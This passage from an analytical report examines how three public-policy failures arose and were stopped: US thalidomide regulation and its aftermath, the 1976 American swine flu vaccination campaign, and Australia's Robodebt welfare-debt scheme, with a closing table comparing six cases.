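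Newspapers portrayed Kelsey as the woman who had saved America's babies. A *Washington Post* story in July 1962 made her famous, President Kennedy gave her a medal in August, and by December she was on Gallup's list of the ten women Americans most admired.

She did not know that thalidomide caused birth defects, and she wrote later that the news from Germany surprised her. She described the agency's objections as largely theoretical and based on a lack of evidence that the drug was safe. During the review she worried more about the nerve damage than about pregnancy. Ruthenberg therefore calls this part of the refusal "a lucky outcome".

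It was lucky that this drug had this defect, but a reviewer who insists on evidence of safety will prevent some harms that nobody has thought of. Kelsey had also come close to identifying the real danger by reasoning from the little that scientists knew.

The 1938 law deserves at least as much credit, because it required Merrell to produce the evidence. In West Germany, a sceptical official would have had no power to stop the sale. But such a law was not enough by itself. Canada also required companies to register new drugs, and it still allowed thalidomide to be sold.

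| Country | How the drug reached patients | Known effect |
|---|---|---|
| West Germany | Over the counter from 1957 | About 5,000 children |
| Sweden | On prescription | More than 100 children |
| Canada | Approved, on sale from April 1961 | Cases from December 1961 |
| United States | Never approved; trial tablets and imports | At least 17 children |
| East Germany | Refused; some smuggled tablets | Between 12 and 80 children |

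Kelsey's superiors could have removed her from the case, as Murray wanted, but they didn't. Warsh (2018), in *Frances Oldham Kelsey, Thalidomide and the Quest for Good Science*, follows the political scientist Daniel Carpenter in stressing that Kelsey belonged to a team applying new professional standards. Not long before, FDA reviewers had gone to expensive lunches with company representatives, and Moulton had told the Senate about the agency's failings. A few years earlier, the same application might have gone to a friendlier reviewer, and anyone who objected might have had less support. Kelsey always said the refusal was a team effort. It plausibly was, but it also took unusual stubbornness to resist a company that called as often as three times a week.

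Luck mattered most in the timing. Kelsey was new and had no backlog, so she could read the file closely. Merrell expected an easy approval and had done careless work. If it had submitted competent trials in September 1960, the FDA might well have approved the drug before Florence's letter arrived, since an ordinary trial of a sleeping pill would not have included women in early pregnancy. The refusal had to last only until German doctors traced the birth defects to the drug, using evidence that came mostly from injured European children.

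The number of American children who escaped harm is uncertain. The FDA historian John Swann says the number of cases "could have been thousands". West Germany had about a million births a year and the United States more than four million, so one year at the German rate of 1961 would have meant around 6,000 affected children. However, German sales took three years to reach their 1961 level, and Americans would have had the drug for only about a year before it was found to cause birth defects. But Merrell had five tons of thalidomide in its warehouses and a sales force ready to promote it. Thousands of cases are plausible but would have required a very successful launch.

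East Germany had even fewer cases, according to some counts, although the border with West Germany was open in Berlin until August 1961. Its central committee of drug experts refused to approve thalidomide, and the known victims were children of women who had taken smuggled tablets. The abstracts of a history of science congress, iCHSTM (2013), trace the committee's legal authority to a directive of 1949. East Germany was a one-party state with a planned economy, like China during the Great Leap, yet it handled thalidomide better than democratic West Germany did. A central decision affects the whole country, whether it prevents harm or causes it. The refusal doesn't show that the committee's experts foresaw the harm, because they may have had other reasons. East Germany was short of the Western currency it would have needed for imports.

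### The 1962 amendments and the cost of caution

Senator Estes Kefauver had tried for years to strengthen the drug laws, but by 1962 his bill was stuck. One of his aides read a speech by Taussig and passed the story to the *Washington Post*. After a public outcry, both houses of Congress approved the bill unanimously.

The Kefauver-Harris Amendments and the regulations that followed in 1963 closed the gap that had let Merrell distribute its tablets. A company now had to submit chemical and animal data before giving an experimental drug to people. It also had to name its investigators, report alarming side effects immediately, and obtain patients' consent. The law required the FDA's explicit approval before a drug could go on sale, whereas previously the agency's silence had counted as approval. Even so, when Kelsey ran the branch that oversaw drug trials, companies again distributed an experimental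 drug, the solvent DMSO, to large numbers of doctors before the agency knew who had it.

The amendments also required companies to prove that a drug worked. The economist Sam Peltzman attacked this requirement in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973). Using data from before 1962, he estimated how many new drugs companies would introduce in a market of a given size. After 1962 they introduced fewer than half as many as his formula predicted. He attributed the shortfall to the amendments and found little sign that patients had benefited in return, since doctors had apparently not wasted much money on useless new drugs before the law changed. He concluded that the amendments had left consumers worse off.

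His central point is that if a new heart drug would save 5,000 lives a year, a two-year delay means 10,000 people die, as many as thalidomide maimed. Nobody photographs those victims, and their families don't know that a drug could have saved them. A reviewer will be disgraced for approving a second thalidomide but will probably hear only from the manufacturer after delaying a good drug. The praise for Kelsey, though well deserved, made that imbalance worse.

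Critics replied that new drugs had already become scarcer before 1962, partly because companies had used up the easier discoveries. In a 1978 study, Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas found that new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States between the early and late 1960s, and about threefold in Britain, where the rules were looser. This suggests that regulation did real damage but caused only part of the decline. Critics also objected that Peltzman's count gave a trivial variation on an old drug the same weight as a cure. His claim that there had been few useless drugs looks doubtful too. The FDA had outside experts review about 3,400 products approved between 1938 and 1962, and eventually judged around three in ten of them ineffective.

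Peltzman was right that delays in approving drugs kill people, though he probably blamed the law for too much of the delay. Thalidomide is a poor argument against him, because the FDA stopped it under the older safety law. A rule requiring proof of effectiveness would have let it through, since thalidomide is an effective sedative. The case supports requiring evidence of safety and supervising trials closely, but it has almost no bearing on whether a company should also have to prove that its drug works. Each added layer of approval keeps out some harmful drugs and delays some good ones, and the best balance depends partly on how quickly reviewers can work. In 1960 the FDA had about a dozen medical officers for new drugs, several of them part-time.

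Some of the caution that followed was excessive. WETA notes that the FDA later excluded women of childbearing age from most clinical studies. The rule protected fetuses, but it left doctors knowing less about how drugs affect women, and gaps in that knowledge persist.

Thalidomide later proved useful. In 1964 Jacob Sheskin, a hospital director in Jerusalem, gave some to a desperately ill leprosy patient to help him sleep, and the man's pain and sores almost disappeared. Doctors now prescribe it under strict controls for complications of leprosy and for some cancers. In Brazil, where leprosy is common and the tablets are easier to get, more children have been born with the same malformations.

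## The American swine flu vaccination of 1976, stopped within weeks

In 1976 the American government set out to vaccinate its whole population against swine flu, which experts feared might cause a pandemic, but the pandemic never came. About 45 million people got the injection, and roughly 450 of them developed a paralysing illness because of it. Monitoring after the vaccine's release detected this harm, which was too rare for any ordinary drug trial to reveal. Officials suspended the campaign on December 16, about eleven weeks after it began. In the thalidomide case, the check that worked was prior approval, which kept the drug out of American pharmacies.

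### From Fort Dix to the whole country

In January 1976 many recruits at Fort Dix, an army training camp in New Jersey, fell ill with respiratory infections. One refused to go to hospital, went on an overnight hike and died. On February 12 the Center for Disease Control (CDC), the federal agency that tracks epidemics, identified swine flu in samples from him and three others. Investigators eventually confirmed thirteen cases, and blood tests suggested that several hundred recruits had caught the virus from one another.

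The government later asked two Harvard professors, a political scientist and a physician, to study what followed. In *The Swine Flu Affair*, Neustadt and Fineberg (1978) explain why the experts were worried. Scientists believed that a similar virus had caused the pandemic of 1918, which killed about 500,000 Americans, many of them young adults. Hardly anyone under 50 had antibodies to the swine flu virus. Flu viruses with new surface proteins had caused pandemics in 1957 and 1968, and most of the vaccine had come too late. This time there were months to prepare. But nobody could find the virus spreading among people outside Fort Dix.

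The CDC's outside advisers on vaccination met on March 10. Most put the chance of a pandemic between 2 and 20%, but none gave a figure aloud. Few expected another 1918, since antibiotics could now treat the pneumonia that had killed many of its victims. They agreed that manufacturers should make enough vaccine for everyone.

Given those beliefs, vaccination was a good bet. The 1957 virus killed more than 60,000 Americans because it infected so many people, though it was not unusually deadly. A 2% chance of a repeat amounts to 1,200 expected deaths, and experts thought flu vaccines were 60 to 80% effective. Vaccinating everyone in time would have prevented at least 700 deaths on average. The side effect, which the advisers didn't know about, would have killed about 100 people.

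The advisers knew that the pandemic might not come, so preparing for one was a gamble rather than an error. But Edwin Kilbourne, a leading flu specialist, had just written in the *New York Times* that pandemics came every eleven years, while a historical review cited by Neustadt and Fineberg found gaps of 10 to 49 years between the definite ones. Officials also wrongly assumed that the vaccine had no serious side effects and that they had to decide at once whether to inject it.

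Their motives were mixed but honest. Several hoped the vaccination program would show the public the value of preventive medicine. Neustadt and Fineberg found no sign of party politics, although it was an election year. President Gerald Ford's aides had warned him that the program could only lose him votes.

### Two decisions made as one

The only real deadline was for ordering eggs. Manufacturers grow flu vaccine in fertilised hens' eggs, and they had just finished the year's ordinary supply. To make a second vaccine by autumn, they had to order more eggs within about two weeks. But nobody could inject that vaccine before the summer, so the government could have ordered it in March and decided later whether to use it.

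David Sencer, the director of the CDC, combined the two decisions. In a memo of March 13 he called the situation "go or no go" and set a goal of immunising 213 million people in three months. He listed four options, and Neustadt and Fineberg believed he had written three of them to be rejected.

Officials described the danger in stronger terms as the news moved up the government. The advisers' 2 to 20% became a "strong possibility" in Sencer's memo. Two days later David Mathews, the health secretary, wrote to the president's budget director that the virus was projected to kill a million Americans that year. Sencer and Millar (2006), in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*, blame a member of Mathews's staff for raising fears of a repeat of 1918, which they say CDC had deliberately played down. But Sencer's own memo listed the 1918 death toll as its second fact.

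Ford's aides thought he could not refuse, because the memo would leak. On March 24 he met with scientists including Jonas Salk and Albert Sabin, the rival inventors of the polio vaccines. He asked for a show of hands, and every hand went up. He asked for objections and got a long silence. Then he offered to hear doubts privately in his office, but apparently nobody came. One scientist later regretted not saying that vaccination should wait until the threat was certain. Many of them thought that Ford had already decided and that they were there for show.

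Some of the doubters were not at the meeting. CDC staff had told a CBS reporter in confidence that the plan was unjustified. Russell Alexander, an adviser who had asked on March 10 what evidence would make them store the vaccine instead of using it, was not invited. Martin Goldfield, New Jersey's chief epidemiologist, objected publicly in April, and a senior colleague who agreed with much of what he said told him it was time to close ranks. None of them suffered anything like Peng Dehuai's fate in China, and newspapers and television reported the critics' views prominently. But professional loyalty kept Ford from hearing most of the doubts before he decided.

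### The proposal to stockpile and wait

Alexander wanted the government to make the vaccine and plan the campaign, but to begin injections only if swine flu broke out again. He thought doctors should be slow to inject foreign material into 200 million people. By June there had been no second outbreak, even in the southern hemisphere, where the flu season was under way. Sabin then changed sides and proposed training volunteers across the country who could vaccinate a whole area within a day or two of an alarm.

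Sencer and his staff raised the serious objection that air travellers could spread a new flu across the country in less than two months, while a vaccination campaign would take two or three, and each injection needed another two weeks to take effect. Neustadt and Fineberg found some of the assumptions behind these estimates weak. For instance, CDC's planners had assumed that emergency clinics would close on Sundays. One state health commissioner claimed he could have vaccinated his state in six weeks.

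The campaign took more than ten weeks to reach about a fifth of the population, which suggests that Sencer was right about speed, though people might have hurried if the flu had been spreading. But going ahead still left most Americans unprotected when the flu season began. Insurers refused to cover the manufacturers against lawsuits, and the manufacturers would not bottle the vaccine until August, when Congress made the government answerable for claims. Injections started on October 1.

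Waiting would have been risky if the virus had returned, but officials could have reduced that risk by agreeing in advance on what would lead them to start the injections. Neustadt and Fineberg think Alexander asked the most useful question, which was what evidence would change the plan. Because nobody answered it, the experts could keep telling Ford that a pandemic remained possible, and they could not be proved wrong however many months passed without an outbreak.

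Kilbourne still defended immediate vaccination decades later, in *Influenza Pandemics of the 20th Century*. Sencer and Millar, who ran the campaign, think overreacting is better than underreacting when lives are at stake, but they concede the decision to start vaccinating people deserves "serious question and debate".

### How officials found the harm

Before the campaign began, the CDC set up a round-the-clock surveillance centre to collect reports of flu outbreaks and illness after vaccination. Its head, Michael Hattwick, expected some damage to the nervous system but did not know how often it would occur.

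The first alarm was false. On October 11, three people over 70 died in Pittsburgh shortly after getting their injections at the same clinic. The county and nine states stopped vaccinating. CDC replied that about 10 to 12 of every 100,000 Americans aged 70 to 74 die on any given day, so some were bound to die soon after an injection. Tests cleared the batch of vaccine, and within days the county and most of the states had resumed vaccinating or were about to. CDC could have published these figures before the campaign began but did not.

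The second alarm was about Guillain-Barré syndrome, in which the immune system attacks the nerves. Weakness usually begins in the feet and spreads upward, sometimes until the patient can't breathe unaided. Most patients recover over weeks or years, but some die. In November a Minnesota doctor reported a case in a vaccinated patient. The doctor had just heard about this possible side effect on a training cassette. Denton Peterson, a state immunisation officer, called CDC on November 24, but the physician he spoke to showed no interest in a single case. Peterson searched the medical literature and found earlier reports. By December 2 Minnesota had three more cases, one fatal, and Alabama had reported three. CDC then began questioning neurologists, eventually in eleven states.

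By December 14 CDC knew of 54 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, 30 of them in people who had been vaccinated in the previous month. That count alone did not show that the vaccine was responsible, because the syndrome also occurs without vaccination. Schonberger, Hurwitz and colleagues, in *Guillain-Barré syndrome*, put the normal rate at 0.6 to 1.9 cases per 100,000 people a year, or roughly 30 to 90 cases among 40 million people in any six weeks. The stronger evidence was that vaccinated people made up about a fifth of the population but more than half of the patients. On December 17 William Foege of CDC estimated that they were developing the syndrome at about four times the normal rate.

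When Sencer consulted the experts by telephone on December 13, most thought the campaign should continue. Three days later, in his third call, about twenty of them agreed to suspend it for a month. They decided they could not ask people to consent to a risk that nobody had yet measured when there was still no swine flu to protect against. Sencer called Washington at lunchtime, Ford agreed, and the government announced the suspension that afternoon.

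Three weeks had passed since Peterson's first call. According to the Ford Library's *Biweekly Status Report on the National Influenza Immunization Program* (1976), clinics gave almost 4.8 million doses in the week of November 21 to 27. At that pace, each additional week of vaccination caused nearly 50 more cases.

### How large the risk was

After the suspension, CDC searched nationwide for cases. *Guillain-Barre syndrome following vaccination in the National Influenza Immunization Program, United States* (1979) reports 1,098 patients who fell ill between October and January, of whom 532 had recently been vaccinated. The rate was higher among the vaccinated in every adult age group, and most of the excess occurred within five weeks of the injection. The extra risk was just under one case per 100,000 vaccinations. Neustadt and Fineberg put the risk of death at one in two million.

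| People vaccinated | Extra cases, at 1 in 100,000 | Extra deaths, at 1 in 2 million |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 (one trial of the vaccine) | 0.03 | Almost none |
| 45 million (the actual campaign) | 450 | About 22 |
| 213 million (the whole population) | 2,130 | About 107 |

No realistic trial could have measured the risk before the campaign. A trial of 3,000 people had only about a 3% chance of producing even one extra case, and doctors would have had no reason to blame the vaccine for that case.

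The table also suggests that stopping prevented almost 1,700 cases, but the real number was probably much smaller. Demand had already fallen from 6.4 million injections a week in mid-November to 2.3 million in mid-December, and there was hardly any suitable vaccine for children. If another ten million people would otherwise have been vaccinated, the suspension prevented about 100 cases.

Some experts continued to doubt the link, since doctors who had heard about it might have been quicker to report vaccinated patients. *Reassessment of the association between Guillain-Barré syndrome and receipt of swine influenza* (1991) reports a search of medical records in Michigan and Minnesota for cases that the first count had missed. NEJM Clinician gives estimates that vaccination raised the risk 4 to 7.8 times over the following six weeks. Studies of later flu vaccines found either no extra risk or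 about one extra case per million, a tenth of the 1976 figure. Sencer and Millar still called the causes of the syndrome unclear in 2006, but biased reporting is unlikely to explain an increase this large.

### Why they could stop

Guillain-Barré syndrome appeared within weeks of vaccination, whereas arsenic takes years to cause symptoms. Cases were also easy to count because sudden paralysis sends people to a neurologist, and doctors knew roughly how common the syndrome was. Patients remembered whether they had been vaccinated, while many of the mothers who took thalidomide had forgotten taking a few sleeping pills. After the vaccination clinics closed, new cases dwindled within about ten weeks.

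The agency that had promoted the campaign was also willing to end it. Sencer had staked his reputation on vaccinating everyone and was nervous about how the White House would react, but he reported the bad news within days. The press made it hard to withhold, since officials could imagine the television pictures of patients in wheelchairs and on respirators. Reporters had exaggerated the Pittsburgh deaths, but they also made it unlikely that anyone could hide a real danger for long.

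Stopping was easier because it seemed to carry little risk. Sencer and Millar point out that if swine flu had been spreading, the vaccine's protection would have far outweighed its risk, and continuing would have been right. Monitoring revealed a side effect, but the lack of an epidemic was the stronger reason to stop, and it had been apparent for months. States, cities and individuals were free to hold back from the national campaign, and some places had already done so for this reason. New York City's health officials took the federal money but waited for signs of a pandemic, and the city vaccinated only about a tenth of its adults, while Delaware vaccinated about 80%.

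### The damage to trust

Critics called the campaign a fiasco and said it had damaged trust in vaccines. The campaign hurt CDC, which reporters had regarded as one of the last federal agencies above suspicion. The new administration replaced Sencer in February 1977. A CDC official blamed the campaign for a rise in measles, because it had taken staff and money from other work.

The suspension also withheld protection against the ordinary Victoria flu strain, because the vaccine for elderly and chronically ill people covered both Victoria and swine flu. When Victoria flu broke out in a Miami nursing home, Joseph Califano, the new health secretary, had to release the combined vaccine. He met his advisers in public, with television cameras present, and won praise even from the *New York Times* editorial writer who had attacked the original campaign.

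It is much less clear that the affair turned the public against vaccines. Neustadt and Fineberg thought the effect on most people was small, but admitted that nobody had good information. When another swine flu caused a pandemic in 2009, officials paid careful attention to the lessons of 1976. Even so, *The Challenge of Providing the Public with Actionable Information during a Pandemic* (Gerwin, 2012) found that the public's view of the vaccine's safety did not match the government's message. The mismatch could be a legacy of 1976, but people have many other reasons to distrust a new vaccine.

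The affair may also have taught officials a worse lesson, that an agency can avoid embarrassment by not looking for side effects. Sencer and Millar call the surveillance system the campaign's "Trojan horse" because CDC's own search for side effects ended its programme. An agency that cares more about its reputation than CDC did could choose not to search.

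## Robodebt: an automated welfare rule in Australia

From July 2015 to November 2019, an Australian government scheme called Robodebt wrongly demanded money from people who had received welfare benefits. A computer compared tax records with welfare records and spread each person's earnings evenly over the year. If the result suggested an overpayment, the person had to disprove it or repay it. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026), a federal judge wrote that the government had unlawfully asserted debts of at least A$1.763 billion against about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them.

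Newspapers were reporting wrong debts within about three months of Robodebt's full launch in September 2016, but the government took almost three more years to stop the scheme. The departments explained away the bad news, and some officials concealed it. In 1976, by contrast, American officials suspended the swine flu vaccination programme three weeks after the first call about a paralysed patient.

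The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by Catherine Holmes, gives the fullest account. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*, a post on the blog barnoldlaw (2023), reprints the commission's overview of the scheme.

### How averaging created false debts

Australian law bases benefits on what a person earns in each fortnight, so that people get help when they need it. The tax office often had only a person's total income for the year. The Department of Human Services, which paid the benefits, divided that total evenly among the fortnights in the period the employer had reported. Employers did not have to give exact dates, so the period was often the whole financial year.

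Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and correctly draws benefits for the other half. Her employer reports A$26,000 for the year. Averaging assigns A$1,000 to each of the 26 fortnights, including the 13 in which she earned nothing. Suppose also that the benefit, using invented rates, is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100.

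| Each fortnight without work | Actual earnings | Averaged earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Income | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit due | A$500 | A$50 |
| Benefit paid | A$500 | A$500 |
| Overpayment | None | A$450 |

Over 13 fortnights, the false overpayment is A$5,850. The department also routinely added a 10% penalty, here A$585, although she owes nothing. Averaging also halves her income in the months she worked, but she claimed no benefits then, so nothing offsets the false debt. If her employer had given the exact dates, the average for the months she worked would have been A$2,000, and the false debt would not have arisen.

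Many recipients had uneven earnings like hers. An analysis on Austaxpolicy found that more than 80% of recipients with variable incomes had periods when their income differed from their average by over A$200 a fortnight. This fits the view of social security researcher Peter Whiteford, who calls averaging "completely flawed" in ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts*.

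### What automation changed

Officials had used tax data to check welfare claims for decades. Each year, compliance officers reviewed the 20,000 or so files most likely to contain a large overpayment. An officer read each file and contacted the recipient. If the figures still didn't match, the officer required the employer to supply more exact pay records. Officers averaged someone's income only as a last resort. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), this apparently caused few errors and hardly any complaints.

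But checking each case was slow. In November 2014 a manager wrote that the data had flagged 260,000 people for the latest year and that staff could review about 30,000. The department counted 866,857 unexamined mismatches from three earlier years and estimated that pursuing them would bring in A$1.2 billion, but it could not pursue them unless it stopped checking each one.

| | Before 2015 | Under Robodebt |
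|---|---|---|
| Cases | About 20,000 a year | 20,000 letters a week from late 2016 |
| Who had to find the evidence | A compliance officer | The recipient |
| When the department averaged income | In limited cases, often with the recipient's agreement | Automatically, if it had accepted no other evidence |
| How far back it looked | It reviewed cases each year | About five years at the launch |

Jason Ryman and Scott Britton, two managers who developed the scheme, believed that the new averaging was the same in principle as the old. The Royal Commission and the anti-corruption commission both accepted that they honestly believed this. The arithmetic was the same, but officers had averaged a person's income only after looking for better evidence. The new system averaged it whenever the person didn't answer a letter, even though failing to answer is no sign that someone earned the same amount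 every fortnight.

Many people had little chance to answer. The department wrote to old addresses and to online accounts that former recipients no longer checked. It left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters to push people onto the website. It asked for details of jobs from up to five years earlier, though its website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. Some people logged on and confirmed that the yearly total was right, and nobody warned them that the department would then average it.

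The department had run a pilot in 2015, in which only about 40% of people made contact. It went ahead with the scheme without properly evaluating the results, much as fisheries officers had stocked Lake Victoria without waiting to see how Nile perch affected Lake Kyoga. By January 27, 2017, it had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online system.

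Staff in the 2015 pilot had also raised debts from tax data when people did not reply, so the error did not originate with the computer. Automation let the department apply the same bad rule to 20,000 people a week. It saved little labour, because the online system worked so badly that the department had to bring in large numbers of temporary staff to handle enquiries. The savings also fell short because officials had overestimated the number and size of the debts they would find. Staff had already reviewed the most suspicious files from those years and had probably found most of the money.

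Compliance officers themselves struggled with the new system, and managers told them to send people back to the website. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme later recommended "genuine and receptive consultation with frontline staff" and better ways for managers to respond to their feedback. This suggests that managers had not listened well. An officer who checks a file can also object to a wrong debt, and organisations lose that safeguard when they replace these officers with AI systems.

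### The advice of 2014

In June 2014 Ryman wrote in an internal paper that the legislation was "not a barrier", because one section of the Social Security Act allowed averaging. The scheme rested on this sincere error. When his branch drafted its proposal that December, it ticked a box confirming that someone had assessed the legal risk, but the National Anti-Corruption Commission found no evidence that anyone had consulted the department's lawyers about the draft. One of those lawyers had earlier worried about the accuracy of the debts and suggested that letters mention a possible debt without giving an amount. Ryman replied that this "would appear to defeat the purpose".

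Welfare policy belonged to a separate department, Social Services, whose officials soon saw the problem. On November 7, 2014, David Mason, a policy director there, wrote that the debts could be incorrect because the law assessed income by the fortnight, and that he could not see how anyone would defend them in a tribunal or court. On December 18 a department lawyer advised, more cautiously, that averaged debts "may not be derived consistently with the legislative framework".

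Nobody passed this on to Human Services before Christmas. Two Social Services officials who had attended October meetings about the plan testified years later that they had found it laughable, or so bad that they wanted to swear. Nobody had silenced them, but they kept their views to themselves at the time, and Human Services seems to have come away thinking that Social Services liked the idea.

The objection did reach ministers in February 2015, in a briefing paper that said the scheme would need new legislation. Scott Morrison, then the minister for social services and later prime minister, signed the paper on February 20 and agreed that the two departments should work on the necessary changes. Such a law would have had to retrospectively change the rules under which people had received benefits, and the Royal Commission thought parliament and the public would have resisted it.

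By March 3 the paperwork no longer mentioned the problem. The proposal drafted for the Cabinet left out averaging and stated that no legislation was needed and that the way the department assessed income would not change. A Cabinet committee approved it on March 25. It was one of 51 proposals the same group of departments had put forward for that year's budget. The package that contained Robodebt was supposed to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

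Prior approval had stopped thalidomide in the United States because Frances Kelsey could keep asking the company for missing evidence. The Cabinet committee that approved Robodebt instead relied on a summary and on the departments' assurance that they had dealt with the legal questions. The National Anti-Corruption Commission thinks competent independent legal advice would very likely have stopped the committee from approving the scheme without a new law. The government has since adopted the Royal Commission's recommendation that such proposals include any legal advice on whether they need legislation.

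### Warnings after the launch

In December 2016 and January 2017, newspapers and social media carried many stories of people with plainly wrong debts. Some had first heard about their debts from debt collectors. There were also reports of a young man's suicide. The Australian Council of Social Service, which represents welfare charities, wrote to the minister for human services that averaging was producing inaccurate debts and that the department was charging people penalties without confirming that it had reached them.

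The Royal Commission concluded that the government should have abandoned or drastically revised the scheme at this point. Ministers instead attacked the critics. They insisted that the system had not changed and that they were recovering taxpayers' money. The department paused the scheme to fix technical faults but kept the averaging.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, an independent official who investigates complaints about government, opened an inquiry in January 2017. Social Services sent him a new opinion in which one of its lawyers called averaging acceptable as a last resort but cited no legislation or court ruling. When he asked for earlier advice, officials gave him the 2014 opinion but falsely told him that Human Services had since changed the plan to let people correct the tax data. The plan had always allowed this.

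In April the Ombudsman reported that the system had technical problems but raised accurate debts "based on the available information", and that its rules reflected the law. Human Services staff had contributed a good deal to the report. The inquiry ended up protecting the scheme, because for the next two years ministers and officials cited the report to journalists, academics and a Senate committee as proof that the scheme was lawful.

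Some recipients challenged their debts before the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, and several of its members ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The department complied with each ruling but kept averaging other recipients' income. It did not appeal to a higher level of the tribunal, where it would have had to defend the method. The tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions, so other recipients were unlikely to know that anyone had won. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021) points out that the right to appeal helped some individuals but left the system in place for thousands who never contested their debts.

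In 2018 one such ruling, which drew on an article by former tribunal member Terry Carney, finally led Social Services to seek outside advice. That August, the law firm Clayton Utz sent a draft concluding that the department could not lawfully determine benefits by averaging. No one acted on the draft or asked the firm to finish it.

Two court cases in 2019 ended the scheme. In March, government lawyers working on the first, *Masterton*, told the department that averaging could not establish the debt. The department recalculated the plaintiff's debt as zero, hoping to end the case before a judge could rule. It also began seeking an opinion from the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, who agreed with the critics in September. The government then settled the second case, *Amato*, and the Federal Court declared that averaged tax data could not by itself prove a debt. On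 November 19, shortly before that settlement became final, the government announced that it would stop raising debts on averaging alone.

### When the error stopped being sincere

In 2021 Justice Murphy of the Federal Court saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful. He said one should usually choose a "stuff-up" over a conspiracy as the explanation (The New Daily, *‘Shameful chapter’: Court approves $1.2b Robodebt settlement*, 2021).

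Two years later, the Royal Commission took a harsher view. It did not believe that anyone closely involved in March 2015 could have thought the plan no longer relied on averaging, or no longer needed a new law. In a sealed chapter, it referred Morrison and five senior officials to the new anti-corruption commission. That body at first declined to investigate, but reversed its decision after its inspector found that its commissioner had mishandled a conflict of interest. It published the allegations and its conclusions in March 2026.

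The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct:

- **Mark Withnell**, a general manager at Human Services, told Social Services officials in February 2015 that the revised plan would not involve averaging. He also deleted averaging from the Cabinet proposal.
- **Serena Wilson**, a deputy secretary at Social Services, intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017.

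It did not refer either of them to prosecutors, because their key admissions could not be used in a criminal trial. It cleared Morrison and the officials Kathryn Campbell, Catherine Halbert and Annette Musolino of corruption, though it agreed with many of the Royal Commission's criticisms of how the departments had run the scheme.

Withnell may have combined an honest error with a dishonest act. The commission suspected that he too may have believed the scheme complied with the law. If so, he lied about how it worked to avoid delaying something he thought was legal.

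The officials he misled are harder to judge. According to the same investigation, by March 25, 2015, two of them knew that the plan involved averaging after all and had come to accept that it needed no legislation. The Royal Commission had found such a change of mind not credible. They may have changed their minds honestly, but they did so within three weeks, under pressure from a budget deadline, and without independent legal advice.

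Morrison has rejected the Royal Commission's findings against him. In his *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct* (2026), he writes that he relied on his departments' advice, that the advice was wrong, and that the scheme began after he had left the portfolio. The anti-corruption commission largely agrees. Ministers had to get through dozens of proposals in a few weeks and depended on officials to check the law. That commission reasons that if Morrison had asked why legislation was no longer needed, his department would probably have assured him that the scheme was lawful.

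This is a good defence against the charge of dishonesty, but a weaker one against the charge of carelessness. Morrison also writes that Social Services "withheld their advice that legislation was required", but the February paper he signed had reported that advice. The departments failed to repeat it in March. His evidence to the Royal Commission that officials had long used averaging is better supported. The Commission called it untrue, but the later investigation confirmed that officers had used averaging as a last resort, after looking for better information.

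From early 2017, whether someone could sincerely believe the scheme was lawful depended on what they had been allowed to see. A minister who had read only the Ombudsman's report could believe it, but an official who knew of the 2014 advice and the tribunal rulings had much less excuse. By August 2018, the department responsible for welfare law had an outside firm's draft confirming the legal objection. Justice Beach wrote in 2026 that if the lack of a legal basis was not clear in March 2015, "it certainly became clear by 2017".

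### Refunds and compensation

In May 2020 the government promised to refund or cancel every debt based wholly or partly on averaging. According to the Royal Commission, it refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts. Some of those people had been overpaid, but nobody knows how many, or whether the sums were large enough to be worth collecting.

The refunds could not undo all the harm. In 2017 the department took A$11,500 without warning from the bank account of Felicity de Somerville, a former nurse who had just finished maternity leave and had already agreed to a payment plan. She told the news agency AAP that the withdrawal left her unable to pay for medical care for her sick daughter, according to Canberra Daily's *Revealed* (2026). Beach refers to "many documented cases" of deaths connected to a Robodebt.

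The first class action, which recipients began the day the government announced the change, ended in 2021 with a settlement of about A$112 million. After the Royal Commission uncovered new evidence, the recipients' lawyers appealed and added a claim of misfeasance in public office, which applies to officials who know they are acting unlawfully or are recklessly indifferent to whether they are. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation, so no court will rule on that claim. The Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) puts the total for this second settlement, including legal and administrative costs, at A$548.5 million.

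The court approved the settlement on June 23, 2026. The settlement also covers people who became mentally ill because of a recipient's death. The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that about 125,000 people have registered. The average payment would therefore be about A$3,500, after A$35 million goes to the company that funded the lawsuit. The same article puts the scheme's total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion, which apparently includes the cancelled debts.

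Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* explains that recipients can choose a fixed payment, due between October 2026 and March 2027, or ask for an individual assessment. Individually assessed payments should start in mid-2028, more than eight years after the scheme ended.

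## What each condition contributed in the six cases

Feedback was slow or distorted in every one of the six cases except the swine flu vaccination, which officials stopped within weeks. In the table, irreversibility means that harm continued after people stopped the action that caused it.

| Case | Centralized authority | Suppressed dissent | Slow or distorted feedback | Irreversibility | Scale | What ended the harm |
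|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great Leap Forward | Present | Present | Present | Partly present | Present | Party leaders reversed their own policy |
| Tube wells | Absent | Absent | Present | Partly present | Present | Well testing, but only in part |
| Nile perch | Partly present | Partly present | Present | Present | Present | Nothing |
| Thalidomide outside the US | Absent | Partly present | Present | Absent | Present | Two doctors' findings, then withdrawal |
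| Swine flu vaccination | Partly present | Partly present | Absent | Absent | Present | Post-release monitoring |
| Robodebt | Present | Present | Present | Absent | Present | Courts |

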